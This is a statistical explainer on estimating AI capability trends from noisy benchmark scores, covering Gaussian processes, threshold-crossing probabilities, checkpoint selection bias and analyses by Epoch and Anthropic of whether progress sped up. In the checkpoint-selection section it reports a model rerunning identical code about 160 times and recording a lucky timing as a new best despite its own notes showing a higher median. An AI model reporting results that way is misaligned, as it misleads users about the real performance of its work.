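| Repeated answers | In proportion to the number of answers | Nothing about the curve | Measures prediction noise directly |

Most of these methods can work together. An analyst could collect repeated answers from merged checkpoints and fit a Gaussian process to the results, provided they estimate the noise variance from the merged checkpoints rather than the originals.

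### When to collect more data

A trend model and repeated answers both reduce noise, so a team can compare them directly. In the running example, prediction noise adds 3 squared points of variance to a score on a fixed test, and small weight changes add 1. The table is calculated for a run level that follows a random walk with a step variance of 1. Its last column shows how far each estimate would lag, on average, just after an unexpected 8-point jump.

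| Estimate of the current run level | Standard error | Lag after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Latest score, one answer per question | 2.0 points | 0 |
| Trend model, one answer per question | 1.2 points | 4.9 points |
| Latest score, ten answers per question | 1.1 points | 0 |
| Trend model, ten answers per question | 0.9 points | 3.4 points |

When its assumptions hold, the trend model reduces benchmark noise as much as sampling five or six answers per question, with almost no extra compute. If capability might have jumped between checkpoints, sampling the extra answers is safer.

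The trend model helps more when progress is slower. With a step variance of 0.1, as might happen late in a run, its standard error with one answer per question would be 0.8 points. The standard error of the latest score alone would be at least 1 point however many answers we sampled per question, because repeated answers don't remove the effect of small weight changes.

A smooth curve would leave out how a particular checkpoint differs from the trend, which is what a team about to release that checkpoint wants to know. The team should instead collect repeated answers from that checkpoint, or add more questions if it needs the general score.

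Zhao and colleagues found that missing data explained much of the poor forecasting on publicly uploaded runs. Those runs had about 7 readings in each stretch of training, compared with 59 in the researchers' other runs. When the researchers thinned the fuller records to match, the accuracy of even the best curve chosen with hindsight fell by 95 per cent of the original gap between the two sets of runs.

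Showing one of the language models the complete curves of three related runs cut its error by 39 per cent. Lin and colleagues' method gives a Gaussian process the same kind of information by building its kernel from earlier runs. More elaborate analysis helped the language models much less. Letting them open files and run code for up to 20 turns, with or without a literature search, changed their skill scores by at most 0.11 and cost 2 to 18 times as much.

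## Deciding whether capability has risen, fallen or sped up

To act on a fitted curve, a team has to use it to calculate the probability of something specific, such as that the newest checkpoint is better than the last, that the model is still improving, or that it has crossed a danger threshold. These probabilities all depend on how the errors at different points on the curve are correlated, which separate error bars don't show.

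### Comparing two checkpoints

Let $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ be the curve's estimated values at checkpoints $a$ and $b$, with variances $V_a$ and $V_b$ and covariance $C_{ab}$. The probability that $b$ is better is

$$P(f_b > f_a) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_b - \mu_a}{\sqrt{V_a + V_b - 2C_{ab}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The covariance is usually positive for neighbouring checkpoints, because their estimates rely on many of the same scores and tend to be too high or too low together. Part of the error therefore cancels in the difference.

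In the middle of a long random-walk series with the usual step variance of 1 and noise variance of 5, each estimate has a standard deviation of 1.0 points, and the errors at neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.64. If the estimated curve rises by 1.5 points from one checkpoint to the next, the rise has a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and the second checkpoint has a 96 per cent chance of being better. Treating the errors as independent would give a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a chance of 85 per cent. The two 95 per cent error bars overlap for more than half their length, so someone who looked only at them might conclude that nothing had changed.

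### The Trend Direction Index

A team deciding whether to continue a run may care more about whether the model is still improving. Jensen and Ekstrøm define the Trend Direction Index as the probability that the curve's slope is positive at a given moment:

$$\text{TDI}(t) = P\big(f'(t) > 0 \mid \text{scores}\big) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu'(t)}{\sqrt{V'(t)}}\right)$$

The slope of a smooth enough Gaussian process is also a Gaussian process, so the analyst can calculate the slope's mean $\mu'$ and variance $V'$ from the same scores. The formulas are the same as for the curve, except that derivatives of the kernel replace the kernel where the slope is involved. A random walk has no slope at any point, so its Trend Direction Index is undefined.

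For the scores 50, 56 and 52, a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 2 gives a slope at the third checkpoint of −0.4 points per checkpoint, with a standard deviation of 1.8. A length scale of 0.5 gives a slope of −2.0, with a standard deviation of 9.7. The index, which is the probability that the slope is positive, is 42 per cent in both cases, but the probability that the third checkpoint is better than the second is 54 per cent with the longer length scale and 13 per cent with the shorter one. The slope at a single point can be almost unknown even when the change between two checkpoints is fairly clear, so a team deciding whether to stop should usually compare two points far enough apart to matter.

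Jensen and Ekstrøm used the index to examine a claim in Danish newspapers that smoking had risen in 2018 for the first time in two decades. Separate tests compared 2018 with each of the previous five years, and three of the five showed no significant difference. Using a Gaussian process, Jensen and Ekstrøm estimated a 95 per cent chance that smoking was rising at the end of 2018, and that the rise had probably started in 2015. They also estimated that the trend had changed direction between three and four times in 20 years, which makes it doubtful that this was the first rise.

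The index depends on how the analyst handles the kernel's settings. With the settings fixed at their most likely values, the probability that smoking had also been rising around 2006 was 86 per cent. When Jensen and Ekstrøm allowed for uncertainty in the settings, the 95 per cent interval for that probability ran from 1 to 98 per cent.

The index also doesn't measure the size of the slope. A model that is certainly gaining a hundredth of a point per billion tokens has an index of 100 per cent, but the gain may not justify more training. Jensen and Ekstrøm suggest replacing zero with the smallest slope that matters, so a team could calculate the chance that the model is gaining at least half a point per billion tokens.

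### Crossing a threshold

The chance that a checkpoint is above a danger threshold $c$ is $\Phi\big((\mu - c)/\sqrt{V}\big)$. The error from using the same questions throughout cancels in a comparison between checkpoints, but not in a comparison with a fixed threshold. Suppose the latest estimate in the random-walk example is 62 and the threshold is 60. If the threshold refers to the score on these questions, the standard deviation is 1.3 points and the chance of having crossed is 93 per cent. If it refers to the general score, data noise adds 2 squared points of variance, which raises the standard deviation to 1.9 points and lowers the chance to 85 per cent.

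A safety team may also want to know whether any recent checkpoint crossed the threshold. If each of five checkpoints has a 10 per cent chance of being above it, the chance that at least one is above it is 41 per cent if the errors are independent, but only 10 per cent if they are perfectly correlated. The simplest way to calculate the actual chance is to draw several thousand whole curves from the fitted model and find the share that are above the threshold at one or more of the five checkpoints.

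The probability at which to act depends on what each mistake costs:

$$p^* = \frac{\text{cost of a needless precaution}}{\text{cost of a needless precaution} + \text{cost of a missed crossing}}$$

If missing a real crossing is nine times as harmful as taking a needless precaution, the team should act once the probability of a crossing reaches 10 per cent. Waiting for 95 per cent would make sense only if a needless precaution were 19 times as harmful as a missed crossing.

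### Picking the best checkpoint

Developers often score several checkpoints and keep the one with the highest score. That score is too high on average, because a checkpoint is more likely to be chosen if noise raised its score. The table shows the size of this bias when all the checkpoints are equally good and their noise is independent.

| Checkpoints compared | Bias with one answer per question (noise variance 3) | Bias with ten answers per question (noise variance 0.3) |
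|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 points | 0.3 points |
| 5 | 2.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 2.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 20 | 3.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 50 | 3.9 points | 1.2 points |

AI models can make the same mistake in their own experiments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a session in which a user asked the model to make some code faster. At the end, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly reruns of identical code, and recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its own notes put the stable median at about 7.58.

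Rerunning the test on only the winning checkpoint removes the bias caused by prediction noise, provided the developer reports only the new score. If the checkpoint also happens to suit these particular questions, the developer needs new ones.

Real checkpoints differ slightly. With the running example's variances of 1 for small weight changes and 3 for prediction noise, the highest of 20 scores will be about 3.7 points above the group's average, but only a quarter of that lead, 0.9 points, is real. A trend model with a separate term for each checkpoint shrinks every deviation from the curve to a quarter, so its estimate for the top scorer is right on average.

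Shrinking every checkpoint's deviation from the average by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged, so it corrects the expected score without improving the choice of checkpoint. Sampling ten answers per question also improves the choice, because the top-ranked checkpoint's true score is then 1.6 points above average instead of 0.9.

### When shrinkage hides a real change

Shrinkage discounts a surprising score as mostly noise, which is a mistake when the model has changed. Suppose a model's true score jumps from 55 to 63, past a danger threshold of 60. The next table gives the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, calculated from the average score or estimate at each checkpoint.

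| Checkpoint after the jump | Latest score alone | Random-walk model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 91% | 6% |
| Second | 91% | 41% |
| Third | 91% | 75% |
| Fourth | 91% | 89% |

A team that acts at 10 per cent would typically act one checkpoint late if it relied on the trend model. If it relied on the latest score alone, it would usually act at once, but it would also raise a false alarm at 17 per cent of checkpoints while the true score was still 55, compared with about 0.1 per cent for the trend model. The team can get most of the benefit of both methods by retesting any checkpoint whose own score suggests a crossing, even when the curve does not.

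Shrinkage understates declines in the same way. If training makes a model 4 points worse, the running estimate falls by only 1.4 points at the first checkpoint afterwards.

### The fall in GPT-3.5's estimated safety

Series of releases are much shorter than series of checkpoints. The GPT-3.5 series of Truong and colleagues, for example, has only four points. Estimated safety was −0.63 for a version dated 25 January 2023, 0.79 for March, 0.99 for June and 0.02 for November, so it rose twice and then fell by 0.97.

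The January date may be wrong. The other three dates match versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI labelled 0301, 0613 and 1106, and OpenAI released a version labelled 0125 in January 2024. If the series includes that version, the correct order is 0.79, 0.99, 0.02 and −0.63, and safety kept falling after November. A Gaussian process would fit either order smoothly, so an analyst should check the dates before adjusting the kernel.

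A fall of 0.97 on the one-parameter scale is large. If the June version had a 73 per cent chance of answering a question safely, the November version would have a 50 per cent chance. The fall is statistically significant if each estimate has a standard error below about 0.35. Reaching that precision takes about 33 well-matched questions per version when answers are independent. Most safety benchmarks are longer than that, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

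It is less clear what the estimate measures. Truong and colleagues exclude safety evaluation from their framework because the correct response can depend on context and values. A developer could therefore lower the estimate on purpose by changing its policy on borderline requests.

A score can also fall because a model stops working on a task sooner. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a task in which a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. Over about 30 attempts each, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged a 51-fold speed-up and its successor, Opus 4.8, averaged a 33-fold speed-up. Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of further improvements, but its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7. A curve through the averages would show a loss of capability, although the main change seems to have been in how consistently the model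 used its capability.

### Epoch's evidence that progress sped up

Finding an acceleration means comparing two slopes, which takes more data than comparing two levels. Epoch AI tried this with its Capabilities Index. It started with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record when they came out. It then fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint, choosing the best breakpoint from 5,000 possible dates.

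The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.85. Gemini 3 Pro set the last record in the data, 154, in November 2025, about 12 points above the record from December 2024. When Epoch resampled the data and repeated the fit, the 90 per cent intervals ran from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint. The evidence for some speed-up is therefore better than the evidence for its size or date. The research group METR separately measures how long a task AI models can complete. On that measure, Epoch found a smaller acceleration, of 40 per cent, in October 2024.

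Epoch compared the two-line fit with a single line using AIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. AIC favoured two lines by a factor of 13.5. With only 17 data points, the usual small-sample correction would reduce that factor to about 4, and the evidence is weaker still because Epoch searched thousands of dates for the breakpoint. Epoch did not test a curve that speeds up gradually, so a smooth acceleration may fit as well as a sudden one.

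Using only record-setting models also introduces selection bias, since a lucky score is more likely to set a record. This bias could raise or lower the ratio. Later years have more candidates for the record, which increases the bias there, but early scores are much noisier, which increases it in the early years. GPT-4's interval runs from 115 to 133, while Gemini 3 Pro's runs from 152 to 158.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

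Anthropic introduced a similar measure in April 2026 to help judge whether AI was accelerating its own research. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI automation compresses two years of progress into one, doubling its pace. Anthropic fits two lines to its own version of the Epoch index and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It uses each model's highest-scoring configuration and leaves out models that don't set a new record.

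Anthropic tried breakpoints at each of the three models before Claude Mythos Preview. The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. It varied this much because the later line is fitted to only a few data points. Anthropic put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above an earlier trend of 13.6 points a year. The next table shows how the slope of a line from that trend to a score 5.8 points above it depends on where the line starts.

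| Breakpoint before the latest release | Later slope, points per year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 48 | 3.6 |
| 6 months | 25 | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 19 | 1.4 |

The same surplus looks like a greater acceleration if it built up over less time. Anthropic also reran the analysis as of each past release, to check whether every new model appears to break the trend at first. It named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, and few of its benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

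Anthropic's error bars may also be too narrow. They come from 100 refits, each using a random 80 per cent of the benchmarks. Leaving out a fifth of the benchmarks changes an average only about half as much as drawing a new set would. Unless Anthropic corrected for this, the bars should be roughly twice as wide.

Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards but denied that AI was the cause. The researchers it interviewed attributed the gains to human work, and Anthropic described these interviews as its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate publicly. Staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the pace of progress, because research also depends on computing power. A slope ratio can't show whether AI was responsible, since the curve would look the same whatever caused the faster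 progress.

### What the later models added

Claude Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, scored about 1 point above the old trend, which is within its error. Opus 4.8 was also on that trend. Neither model set a record, so neither changed the slope ratio. They are still evidence against a general acceleration, although they may belong to a smaller model class than Mythos Preview.

In June, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 an index score of 161.3 and the best Mythos Preview snapshot 158.9. Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic concluded that capability had shifted up once and then continued at the old pace, because a compounding acceleration should have widened the gap.

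That conclusion fits the scores, but so does a doubled pace. Over the nine weeks between the two releases, the old pace predicts a gain of 2.4 points and a doubled pace predicts 4.7. If the errors are independent, the published intervals imply a standard error of about 2.7 points for the measured gain. Choosing the highest-scoring Mythos Preview snapshot for the comparison also makes the gain look smaller than it was.

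A change in hardware can look like an acceleration in capability, as happened on the task of speeding up small-model training. Anthropic had published an average speed-up of 42 times for Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5 achieved 70 times, an apparent improvement of 64 per cent. But the earlier tests had run on whatever type of processor was available. When Anthropic tested both models on the same type, Mythos Preview reached 61 times and the improvement shrank to 14 per cent.

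Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports a score of 162.1, with an interval from 158.0 to 167.3. This was nominally Anthropic's highest score, but it was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend. Anthropic did not count it as a new record for the slope ratio and called the picture "not conclusive".

### What a Gaussian process would add with ten releases

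A Gaussian process could improve on the two-line method by giving less weight to models with uncertain scores and by letting the pace change gradually, so that the result wouldn't depend on a single breakpoint. It could also use models that didn't set records. Ingram's tennis model combined results from different court surfaces, and a similar kernel could combine Opus and Mythos models while allowing for a lasting difference between them.

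It would add little information about the current pace. Suppose a developer has ten releases, three months apart. Nine lie exactly on a line that rises by 13.6 points a year, and the tenth is 5.8 points above it. We treat the line as known and model departures from it with a Matérn 3/2 kernel, using a prior standard deviation of 5 points and a noise variance of 3, which matches the published interval for Mythos Preview.

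| Length scale | Estimated current pace, points per year | Standard deviation before seeing the scores | Standard deviation afterwards | Chance that the pace has at least doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 19.5 | 35 | 33 | 41% |
| 1 year | 20.4 | 8.7 | 7.3 | 18% |
| 4 years | 15.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 | Below 0.1% |

The ten scores barely reduce the uncertainty in the current pace, so the answer depends mostly on the assumed length scale. Analysts will find a doubling quite plausible if they believe that progress can change direction within months, but will rule it out if they believe that it changes over several years.

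We can't use the scores to choose between these beliefs either. They are only about 2.5 times as likely under a length scale of four years as under one year, and the scatter of real scores around the line would weaken even that evidence. In Jensen and Ekstrøm's simulations, some fits to small, noisy datasets became a flat line or passed through every point, and the smallest datasets they simulated had 25 observations.

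The analyst should therefore choose a range of length scales before the new score arrives, perhaps based on other developers' releases, and report the result for each. The model should also allow for a single upward shift, as in Anthropic's explanation, because a smooth curve can only fit a shift as a temporary speed-up.

More releases would help far more than a better kernel. Six months after an upward shift, the predicted score would be about 7 points higher if the pace had doubled than if it had returned to its old rate, a gap two and a half times the standard error of the difference. After a year, the gap would be nearly 14 points.
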